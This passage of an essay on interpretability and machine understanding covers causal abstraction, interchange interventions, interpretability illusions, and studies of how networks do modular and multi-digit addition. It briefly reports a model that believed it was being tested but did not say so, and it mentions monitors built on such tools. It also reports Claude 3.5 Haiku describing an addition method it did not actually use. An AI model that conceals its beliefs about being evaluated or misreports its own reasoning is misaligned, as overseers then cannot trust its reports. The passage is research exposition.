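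People aren't perfectly consistent either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave everyday problems about causes to people and to 46 open-weight models. Both sometimes changed their answers when only the framing of a problem changed, often on the same problems, and guessing or inattention couldn't fully account for the people's errors. So some inconsistency is compatible with the understanding we normally credit to people. But the study didn't test how people do on three seats with a pencil and paper, and I expect most adults would do very well.

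### Planets without Newton

We can also test what a model treats as the same situation by teaching it something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, call their method an *inductive bias probe*. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data fit several. (Despite the name, this kind of probe doesn't read activations.)

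For Othello, they randomly labelled each board position 0 or 1. They trained the model briefly on 100 labelled examples, had it label new games, and repeated this with 100 different sets of labels. If the model generalises from the board, two games that reach the same board should always get the same label, and games that reach different boards should often get different ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for labelling the same boards alike and 0.62 for labelling different boards differently. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning Othello did not seem to help.

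That conclusion would be too strong. When the transformers were instead trained to identify which colour has more discs on the board, the one that had learned Othello reached 95.6% accuracy and the untrained one 75.4%. The Othello model probably could not have had such an advantage without having learned something about the board. Its low score for telling boards apart may partly reflect a tendency to give similar boards similar labels, which is sensible for most tasks but not when the labels are random. It tended to group boards that have the same legal moves, much as the taxi model stores corners with the same legal moves close together.

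In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of planetary positions from simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to give the strength of the gravitational force on a planet, and had a program search for a formula that fitted its answers. The correct formula is Newton's law,

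F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none of them was right. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't even include the distance. A simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

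They also ran a small test on three 2025 language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model got 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. The models had certainly read about Newton's law, so they seem to have missed that it applied. The test would be worth repeating with current models that can run code, since multiplying each known force by the squared distance would reveal the pattern.

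But a model that hasn't learned Newton's law may have learned something else useful. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the orbit model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens and had to learn from scratch which tokens stand for nearby places. It never learned this well enough to work out distances accurately. Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear probes could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes read the force better than the dimensions. They call the first model Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

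Their task was easier than the original one, because the sun always had the same mass and the force therefore depended only on the planet's position. They also didn't alter the internal states to check that the models use them. Still, the result suggests that a network that predicts orbits well has some world model, though it may be the wrong one for the question we are asking, or at least a shallower one. The Keplerian model also predicted ordinary orbits more accurately than the other model, just as LOOK-UP did better on Dr Benchmark's test.

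A sudden push could distinguish the two models. Suppose something knocks a planet onto a new orbit halfway through the sequence. From then on, the planet is in the same situation as one that has always been on that orbit. The model with two positions should predict both planets' paths equally well once both of its positions come from after the push. The model with 100 positions would fit one ellipse to pieces of two, and would probably get the first planet wrong until all 100 positions came from after the push.

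## How can a dependency be found inside a network?

Liu and colleagues could read the gravitational force from the activations of their small "Newtonian" transformer, but they didn't check whether the transformer uses it. Even if editing the force had changed the predicted orbit, that would have shown only that the two are connected in some way. To find a dependency inside a network, we have to show that one internal quantity determines another in the way a given rule requires.

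Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that in one sense we already know every causal fact about a neural network, since we have its weights and can calculate what would follow from changing any of them. But nobody can see from billions of multiplications whether a network is adding two numbers. Their theory, causal abstraction, starts with a simple causal model of how the network might do a task. We then check whether interventions on the network have the same effects as the matching interventions on the model.

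### Swapping one step of a calculation

Suppose a network takes three numbers, a, b and c, and always outputs their sum. Perhaps it adds the first two and then the third:

S = a + b

output = S + c

These two equations are the *high-level causal model*. They are a guess about the network, written in the notation from section 1. To test the guess, we need an *alignment map*, which assigns a part of the network to each variable and specifies which activity in that part counts as which value. For example, it might assign S to the 17th number (or *neuron*) in the activation at layer 3. The map leaves out any part of the network that has no variable.

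The test is an *interchange intervention*. We run the network on one input, the *base*, but overwrite the part assigned to S with the activity that part has when the network runs on another input, the *source*. With the base (1, 2, 3), the causal model gives S = 3 and an output of 6. With the source (4, 5, 9), it gives S = 9 and an output of 18. If we put the source's S into the base calculation, the causal model outputs 9 + 3 = 12. We then make the same swap in the network and see whether it also outputs 12, which neither input produces on its own.

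This particular pair has a flaw, though. In the base, c is 3, the same as S, and in the source both are 9. If the part we swapped really holds c, the output will be 3 + 9, which is also 12. Changing the source to (4, 5, 7) tells the two apart:

| What the swapped part really holds | Output with source (4, 5, 9) | Output with source (4, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
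| c | 12 | 10 |
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 15 | 13 |
| a + b + c | 18 | 16 |

Researchers therefore try a large number of pairs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA:

IIA = swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same output / all swaps

If the causal model and the network agree after every possible swap, the causal model is an exact abstraction of the network, at least for swaps of this kind. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that we can expect only an approximate abstraction in large language models. So *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses IIA as a graded measure of how faithful a causal model is to a network. Whether a score is high depends on the task. For example, guessing on a yes-or-no task scores about 0.5.

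Section 3 raised the worry that overwriting an activation may put a network into a state it never reaches by itself. Interchange interventions partly address this, because the value we write in comes from a real run of the network. The combination can still be new, since the rest of the activation comes from a different run.

An alignment map always discards detail, and Geiger and colleagues prove that it does so by some combination of ignoring variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. They illustrate merging values with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. A causal model with the values "red" and "not red" describes what the pecking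 depends on better than a model with a separate value for each shade.

### When many neurons share a variable

A network has no reason to keep S in a single neuron. Suppose that two neurons hold these mixtures of S and c:

h₁ = S + 2c

h₂ = 2S − c

and that the network calculates its output as 0.6h₁ + 0.2h₂, which always equals S + c. For the base (1, 2, 3), the neurons are at 9 and 3, and the output is 6. For the source (4, 5, 7), they are at 23 and 11, and the output is 16. Swapping only h₁ gives 14.4, and swapping only h₂ gives 7.6. Neither is 12, so a search through single neurons would conclude that the network has no S.

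But we can describe the same two numbers along different axes. The combination (h₁ + 2h₂)/5 always equals S, and (2h₁ − h₂)/5 always equals c. If we rotate the axes to these two directions, replace the first coordinate with the source's 9, keep the base's 3 as the second, and rotate back, both neurons become 15. The output is then 0.6 × 15 + 0.2 × 15 = 12.

Nobody knows the right axes in advance, and a real activation has thousands of them. *Distributed alignment search*, which Geiger and several colleagues introduced in 2023, learns them:

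1. Pick a layer, and start with a random rotation of its activations.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both activations. Copy the first few coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
3. Compare the output with the one that the causal model gives after the same swap, and adjust the rotation slightly to make that output more likely.
4. Repeat with many pairs, then measure the IIA on pairs that the search hasn't used.

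The search changes only the rotation and leaves the network's weights alone.

### Prices, beliefs and capitals

In the original method, researchers had to choose how many coordinates to copy, or try one number after another. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, in which the search learns this number too. The paper applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights that gives each token an activation of 4,096 numbers.

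Alpaca's task was to say yes only if a price lies between two limits. Wu and colleagues compared four causal models that all solve it perfectly. The table gives each model's highest IIA across the layers and tokens they searched, which makes all four look better than a typical score would.

| What the causal model works out on the way | Highest IIA |
|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 |
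| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 |
| The middle of the range, to see how far away the price is | 0.70 |
| The range, as a single unit | 0.72 |

Alpaca answered only 85% of the questions correctly, so the first two scores are about as high as one could expect. The last two are much less impressive than they look, because a baseline for those models is about 0.60.

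A swap can tell these models apart. Suppose the base is a price of $9 with limits of $2 and $6, and the source is a price of $1 with limits of $3 and $8. The right answer to both is no, because $9 is too high and $1 is too low. But the source price is below its upper limit. If we copy only that fact into the base, where the price is already above the lower limit, the answer should change to yes.

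Wu and colleagues also checked that the result held beyond the inputs used in the search. They learned a rotation with the limits fixed at $5.49 and $8.49, then used it with limits of $2.51 and $5.51, and the IIA was 0.95. It was 0.83 both when they put irrelevant text before the question and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of yes or no. On 1,000 questions that Alpaca got wrong, the IIA was still 0.71, so Alpaca may have been using the same method and narrowly missing the right answer. Each variable occupied only 5% to 10% of the activation's dimensions.

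A 2025 study by Nikhil Prakash and colleagues found a more surprising structure in how language models keep track of what characters believe. The researchers gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model from Meta, short stories in which two people each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes is in the cup. In the source story, the drinks are different and the right answer is the first one mentioned, tea. When the researchers made a swap of this kind at the last token in late layers, the model answered "tea", copying the source's answer. The same swap in the middle layers made it answer "beer".

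"Beer" is the first drink in Carla's own story, but it isn't the right answer to either question. So in the middle layers, the activation seems to hold something like "the first drink mentioned", which the model then uses to look up the word. Prakash and colleagues found similar labels for the characters and containers, and another that the model uses when the story states whether one person can see what the other is doing.

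Anthropic's researchers used a different technique in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a second network to break the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku into *features*, each of which ideally stands for one concept. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active, and the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones from a matching prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia gave "Atlanta", and those for the Byzantine Empire gave "Constantinople".

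This is good evidence that the model works out the state as a step toward finding the capital, but it comes from a handful of demonstrations rather than a success rate over thousands of random pairs. The researchers also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the one through Texas, and reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

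### Can any network match any algorithm?

The rotation in these searches is a fairly limited kind of alignment map. It can find new axes, but can't bend or fold the space of activations. The theory doesn't require this limit, and some information in networks does seem to need a more flexible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we remove the limit, the method no longer tells us anything. Their theorem has five assumptions:

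- We can list the possible inputs one after another, as we can with pieces of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, *any* algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network, with an IIA of 100%.

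Roughly, this works because each input produces a different activation. A map with no limits can therefore identify the input from the activation, run the algorithm itself, and output the results as the values of S and the other variables. After a swap, it can look up the output that the algorithm would now give and return an activation that leads to it. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct, because the researcher's map contains a hidden version of LOOK-UP that runs the algorithm.

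Such a map might be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of different complexity. One task was to continue sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The causal model's one variable records whether the second sentence starts with the first or the second name. With a flexible map, they reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. They got over 80% on a small untrained network designed to compare pairs of shapes.

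Each "shape" was a list of four numbers, and the network had to decide whether the first pair of shapes matches if and only if the second pair does. In the trained network, rotations found the variables easily in early layers but much less well in the third layer. With flexible maps, every layer scored nearly 100%, so a researcher who used only flexible maps would lose information about what each layer does.

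Sutter and colleagues also tried a silly algorithm, which copies the first shape and then works out the answer in one step. The theorem guarantees a perfect map for it, but no map they trained did better than about 50%. This result is more reassuring than their others, though perhaps only by accident, since they think their maps were too small.

### Walls that run word processors

This problem is familiar in philosophy. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton (the kind of simple machine described in section 7). A rock, for example, passes through a series of slightly different physical states as it warms and cools. If a program goes through states A, B and A, we can label the rock's first three states A, B and A, and the rock has then "run" the program. John Searle similarly remarked that the wall behind him, described in the right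 way, was running the word processor WordStar.

David Chalmers gave the standard reply in 1996. An object implements a program only if it goes through the right states and would also have done so if the input had been different. When the program's state has several parts, each must correspond to a separate part of the object.

Causal abstraction already includes the first requirement, since every swap tests what the network would do under other conditions. Sutter and colleagues have therefore shown that the first requirement isn't enough. Their maps don't meet the second, because they mix all the neurons in a layer before dividing them up, so S and c can each be spread over the whole layer. A rotation also mixes the neurons, but in a much more limited way.

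### Swaps that mislead

Limiting ourselves to rotations doesn't remove every problem. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an *interpretability illusion* that needs nothing more than a simple direction. Take a network with three neurons that copies a number x to its output:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output depends on x through the third neuron. The first neuron also holds x, but the rest of the network doesn't use it. The second would affect the output if its value changed, but it is always 0.

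We now swap along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. If x is 1 in the base and 3 in the source, the total h₁ + h₂ must rise from 1 to 3. The swap adds 1 to each of the two neurons, which changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The same holds for any other pair of numbers. The IIA is 100%, so we would conclude that the network's x is in the first two neurons, but the swap has actually used the information in one idle neuron to activate the other.

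Makelov and colleagues propose to detect this by removing the part of the direction that the output ignores, here h₁, and making the swap again. With only h₂ left, nothing happens, since it is 0 in both runs. Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others replied that this check also rejects explanations that almost everyone would accept. In their view, the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in real models came from the way they trained and evaluated the directions. (Geiger is an author of both papers.)

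The illusion matters much less for the causal-use test than for monitoring or removing x. The three-neuron network's output does depend on x, and the swap's result is wrong only about which neurons carry it. Someone who wanted to monitor or remove x would therefore target the wrong neurons.

### Several causal models for one network

Another problem arises even when every swap works as intended. Suppose a network holds a, b and c in three neurons and adds them in a single step, so it never calculates a + b separately. The direction that combines the first two neurons equally can still serve as S. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7), a swap along this direction raises a + b from 3 to 9 by adding 3 to each of those neurons, and the output is 12, which is correct. If we instead test the causal model that adds b and c first, the swap raises b + c from 5 to 12, and the output is 13,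 which is also correct. Both causal models have an IIA of 100%, and so would a third that adds a and c first.

Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that this isn't rare. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could check every candidate explanation. They found that several algorithms could align with the same network, and that a single algorithm could align with several parts of it.

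The two best models of Alpaca are much more compatible. One has a variable for the lower limit, and the other adds a variable for the upper limit, so the second is a more detailed version of the first. The rival models of the three-number adder conflict over the order of the steps, but in all of them the output depends on a, b and c in exactly the same way. On Dellsén's view, the rivals may therefore differ very little in the understanding they would represent. The order of the steps matters more to someone who thinks that understanding consists in a particular way of working things out.

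We can sometimes choose between rival explanations by giving the network a second task. Suppose it must also report whether a + b is more than 10. If the network really uses S, then S should feed into both answers, and a single swap of its value should change both correctly.

### Which remedies work?

The simplest remedy for the triviality result is to allow only rotations, or only individual neurons. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this. As one of their language models learned to continue the sentences about Juana and Kristi, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's performance, while the most flexible map's score was near 100% all along. They lean towards linear maps here but say they can't formally justify the choice. But if the network encodes something in a curved way, a rotation will miss it, and we would wrongly fail the network.

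Researchers mostly turned to rotations and features because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked instead at what each neuron adds to the output, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. If this holds up, we could more often use maps that don't mix neurons, which would bring back Chalmers's second requirement. But facts are usually spread over many neurons, so a variable like S might be too.

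Testing on new inputs is more informative, provided they don't repeat details the map could have memorised. The flexible maps got perfect scores on sentences that weren't in the training set, but those sentences used the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map with names it had never seen, the IIA was low, which suggests that the map had memorised what to do with particular names rather than found something in the network. The rotation for Alpaca passed a test of this type when the limits changed.

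Testing an untrained network shows how much of a score the map can produce when the network has learned nothing. Wu and colleagues ran their search on a LLaMA model with random weights, whose accuracy on the price task was near zero, and got an IIA of up to 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer would get. They also found directions that made the model answer "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". But the score fell to 0% on every check with changed inputs.

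A network with random weights still carries information about its input, and a map can use that information. If a flexible map scores 100% on both an untrained network and a trained one, we can't tell from the scores whether either network has the variable, so we can't conclude that the trained one lacks it.

These checks detect different failures. New inputs expose a map that has memorised, but they would not expose the three-neuron illusion, which works for every x. None of the checks guarantees that only one explanation fits. The Alpaca result passes the checks that apply to it. A rotation was enough, it worked with new limits and new wording, and the untrained model's score fell sharply.

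Another remedy would be to count the map as part of the explanation, as Wilkenfeld's account suggests. The minimum description length from section 2 would then be the combined length of the causal model, the map, and a list of the swaps that came out wrong. A rotation for Alpaca contains 16.8 million numbers, although the search uses only a fraction of its dimensions. A map that has to store a separate entry for every input would give a greater total length than almost any alternative. Researchers have proposed similar measures for probes, but Sutter and colleagues note that the debate about probes never settled how to balance simplicity against accuracy.

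### A faithful model can still be wrong about the world

These methods test whether a network implements a causal model. A high IIA is not evidence that the causal model correctly describes the world.

Suppose we train a network on thousands of falls, and it learns the rule from section 2 that uses the spring balance's reading to calculate the distance. The causal model "the distance depends on the reading" would pass every swap, even though the rule fails when someone jams the needle. The swaps would correctly show that the network's answer depends on the reading, but the actual distance does not depend on it.

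*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes an explanation that gives the same outputs as a network from one whose steps also match the network's own. Causal abstraction is meant to get us from the first to the second. For the causal-use test, we also need to compare those steps with the world. We can do this by choosing swaps and questions, such as jamming the needle, for which the network's model and the true model give different answers.

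How much this adds depends on the task. In Alpaca's case it adds nothing, because the instruction itself defines which prices count. Which state capital is correct depends on which state the city is in, so the model with Texas features has the right structure, at least for this question. The belief-tracking result covers much less of its subject. The mechanism reflects the fact that people's beliefs depend on what they see. But beliefs also depend on what people hear from others, misremember and guess, and the story about two people filling containers includes none of these. We can't conclude from these swaps that the model would correctly track a belief based on a rumour.

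A network can also have true information about the world without the causal structure we were looking for, if it uses a correct method that nobody thought to test. A low IIA for one causal model is therefore evidence against that model as a description of the network, and only indirect evidence against the network.

### How far the method reaches

Causal abstraction requires someone to guess the algorithm first. That is easy for adding three numbers and manageable for comparing prices. But Section 9 describes a small network that added numbers in a way hardly anyone would have guessed, and nobody can write down the causal model for something like a large model's knowledge of medicine.

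The teams with the best access to frontier models have largely stopped trying to explain them completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to try to fully understand networks' mechanisms by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team has shifted to work that should help with safety within about 18 months, partly because a complete account has proved difficult. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, which it explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

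Looking inside the network is still important. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models do more of their reasoning in activations instead of text, changing "1.62" to "9.8" in a model's written steps will tell us less about how it reached its answer.

Lindsey thinks the most promising approach is to translate activations into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. When they used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed that someone was testing it but didn't say so. Anthropic already uses monitors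 based on such tools, though Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

These descriptions don't require anyone to guess an algorithm, which is a great advantage in a large model. But a description of one activation may indicate that the model is thinking about the Moon's gravity without showing that the answer depends on it, so it is closer to the inner-variables test than to the causal-use test. We could combine the two methods. If the description mentions the Moon's gravity, we could replace that with the Earth's gravity, rebuild the activation from the edited text, and let the model continue. If the answer then changed from 7.3 metres to 44.1, that would be evidence of the dependence, provided that the edit changed nothing else.

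## Do models learn principles or many shortcuts?

In the generality test, we check whether one compact mechanism produces a system's right answers or whether each group of cases has a mechanism of its own. The best-understood network that does well on this test is tiny and can do only one thing. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with a single layer to add numbers modulo 113. (Neel Nanda also co-wrote one of the Othello studies in section 6.)

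Adding modulo 113 is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. Ordinarily 55 + 71 is 126, which is one full turn plus 13, so here 55 + 71 = 13. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them. Each number was just a token, so nothing in the data directly indicated that 55 comes after 54.

The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it hadn't been trained on, much as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this kind of late jump *grokking*.

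### Addition on a circle

The network represents each number as an angle. On the simplest circle, a full turn is 113 steps, so each step is about 3.19°. That puts 55 at 175.2° and 71 at 226.2°. Adding these angles gives 401.4°, which is a full turn plus 41.4°, the angle for 13. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because a full turn leads back to the same point on the circle.

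Inside the network, an angle x appears as two numbers, its cosine and its sine, which give the point's horizontal and vertical position. The network combines them in the way the angle-addition formulas require:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 55 and 71, the first formula gives (−0.997)(−0.692) − (0.083)(−0.722) = 0.75, which is the cosine of 41.4°.

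The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer, 13, scores 1, but 12 and 14 score 0.998, so a tiny error could give one of them the highest score. The network avoids this by using several circles at once. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five, with steps 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large as on the simplest circle. The right answer scores 1 on all five. On the first, the next-highest scores are 0.998, for 5 and 21, but those answers score below zero on two of the other circles. If we weight the circles equally, 13 gets a total of 5, while 5 and 21 get about 1.4 each, and 12 and 14 get about −2 each.

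Interventions support this account. The network's predictions got clearly worse when the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from its output, and improved when they removed everything except those five. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using one frequency, and accuracy didn't change.

Other networks may do the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms.

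### From memorising to a rule

Accuracy jumped suddenly, but the learning that led to the jump was gradual. Nanda and colleagues tracked this learning by removing the five frequencies from the output at each stage and checking how much worse the network did on its training sums.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers and did not use its circles. From then until about pass 9,400, removing the frequencies did more and more damage, so the network must have been switching to the circles even for sums it had already memorised. Its results on new sums hardly changed during this time. It started getting new sums right only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when it shed the memorised answers.

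*Weight decay*, a part of the training that penalises large weights, pushed the networks to switch from memorised answers to the circles, which need smaller weights. Without weight decay or something like it, the networks never grokked.

Someone who had tested only the network's answers after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had only memorised its sums, although the general mechanism had already formed. So a what-if test can underestimate what a network has learned as well as overestimate it.

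Researchers who look inside a network can also underestimate it by mistaking a single rule for many special cases. When researchers examined transformers that had learned to multiply modulo a prime number, they found a mixture of all the possible frequencies and no obvious rule. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they had used a mathematical tool suited to addition rather than multiplication. Analysis with a tool suited to multiplication shows that the network converts multiplication into addition. We can do the same by hand modulo 7, where every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, we can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which equals 5, as does 12 modulo 7.

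### Does the adding network understand addition?

Beckmann and Queloz divide the understanding a model might have into three tiers. *Conceptual* understanding connects different descriptions of one thing, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "the orange bridge in San Francisco". *State-of-the-world* understanding connects things into facts and tracks those facts as they change, as Othello-GPT does with its board. *Principled* understanding connects many facts through the rule behind them, and their main example of it is the adding network.

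They argue that this network meets the main conditions that philosophers set for explanatory understanding. Its mechanism relies on true facts about angles. It unifies thousands of sums under one rule, as Friedman and Kitcher require, and the rule is much shorter than a list of those sums, as Wilkenfeld requires. It also gives the right answer in new cases, an ability that Hills and Grimm emphasise. They also find a counterpart to justification, because the network applies its rule consistently over a wide range and weight decay favours simplicity.

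A clock seems to meet several of these conditions too. Five hours after 9 o'clock, the hour hand points to 2, since 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. The mechanism is compact, covers every case and relies on facts about circles, but hardly anyone would say that the clock understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that a clockmaker designed the clock, whereas the network developed its mechanism from examples. But this is only a difference in history, since a blank network would produce the same sums if an engineer typed in the same weights.

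A sceptic can also object that it is possible to compute a result by a principle without grasping why the principle holds. In Grimm's calculator example (section 2), the machine's method is good, but neither the machine nor its user sees that the sum must come out as it does.

Part of this objection is testable. To see why 55 + 71 must be 13 here, a person has to see how the answer depends on the modulus, 113, and so that it would be 26 if the modulus were 100. The network has no variable for the modulus. It resembles the version of EQUATION in which the programmer typed in 9.8 as a fixed number. It captures how the answer depends on the two numbers being added, but leaves implicit how the answer depends on the modulus. On Hitchcock and Woodward's view, the network has therefore learned a shallower generalisation, though still a generalisation. Researchers could train a network with the modulus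 as a third input, hold back some moduli, and test whether it can add with those.

Even that network would not represent the angle formulas in a form it could question or prove. If understanding a principle requires this, the adding network doesn't understand the formulas. But many people who can add well couldn't prove anything about addition either, and we usually say they understand it to some degree.

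Beckmann and Queloz themselves point out another limit, that the network's understanding is *crystallised*, meaning it stops developing when training ends. *Fluid* understanding is the ability to find a new principle while working on a problem. They thought language models were weak at this, but the ARC-AGI-3 scores in section 5 suggest that the best models have since become much better at it.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

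A language model has to do much more than arithmetic, so it is less clear that it would learn anything so tidy. The Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" (section 8) also traced how it adds 36 and 59 without writing anything down. They describe the result in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability.

The model adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. On the rough path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. On the exact path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

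When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They checked its internal features while it answered the sum in that conversation and found the same two paths as before. The model therefore fails the part of the explanation test that compares a system's explanation with how it reached its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the two differ because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

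This failure is fairly mild. The method the model described is a correct way to get 95, and someone who asks how we got 95 often wants a reason to believe the answer, not an account of what happened in our brains. People are also often wrong about how they reached an answer. But the reply shows that we can't learn a model's method just by asking for it.

The model also uses the exact path when nobody has asked it to add. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 became active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is the volume number plus 1959, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a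 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

### A bag of tricks or a set of circles?

Two studies of similar language models reach apparently opposite conclusions about their arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J and found what they call a *bag of heuristics* rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers do most of the arithmetic, and most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all the answers in that range. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little to the score of 158, which ends up with the highest score.

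The researchers sorted 91% of these neurons into types of heuristic, then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums to which that type applied, and by less on other sums. They also followed Pythia through its training and saw nothing like grokking. The heuristics accumulated gradually and were the main mechanism from the earliest stage at which the model could do arithmetic well.

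In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied two of the same models and a close relative of the third. They found that the models represent each number from 0 to 99 by its position on a line and on four circles, which take 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps to go round. To test whether the models use these positions, they replaced the activation for a number with one rebuilt from the line and circles alone. At the best layer, this had about 86% as much effect on the right answer as the full activation. In GPT-J, some of the middle layers combine the circles for the two numbers into circles for their sum, and later layers read off the answer. The small adding network uses the same method with different circles. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two sets of circles, and they note that Nanda and colleagues couldn't isolate it in the small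 network either.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Viewed alone, a neuron that responds when the sum ends in 5 is a heuristic, but it also detects a position on the ten-step circle. Even in the adding network, each circle gives only a partial answer. So finding many parts that each do a little doesn't show that a system lacks a principle. It matters more whether the parts follow one scheme that we can state briefly and that determines what happens in every case.

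The adding network comes close to this, since its five frequencies and the angle formulas account for nearly everything it does. The language models fall well short. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's most important neurons with formulas based on the circles, they recovered roughly 75% of the real neurons' performance. GPT-J gets about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong. It also represents numbers from 100 upwards in a distinctly different way from smaller ones, which would be unnecessary if it used a single scheme for all numbers. It seems to have learned parts of a principle, along with many special cases.

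### Local rules in Othello

Section 6 left open whether Othello-GPT has one general rule about trapped discs or hundreds of narrow ones. Beckmann and Queloz describe research suggesting that it has many narrow ones. Some of the model's neurons apply local rules, such as one that updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Others detect specific patterns that make a move legal. "Clock neurons" track how far the game has progressed and raise the scores of moves that are common late in the game, such as those at the edge of the board.

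Narrow rules can work well in such a small world. We could write a separate rule for each combination of square, direction and number of trapped discs that could make a move legal. By my count, this takes only 960 rules, which would allow every legal move and no illegal ones. We can therefore infer little from near-perfect accuracy about which kind of mechanism the network has. On Wilkenfeld's account, a player with 960 rules understands Othello less well than one who knows a single rule about straight lines, even if they always make the same moves. The difference would show on a ten-by-ten board, where the second player could carry on but the first would need hundreds of new rules.

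Addition has no such limit. No matter how many special cases a model learns, there are always longer numbers, and Nikankin and colleagues point out that no heuristic is likely to cover them all.

### Valid arguments with silly conclusions

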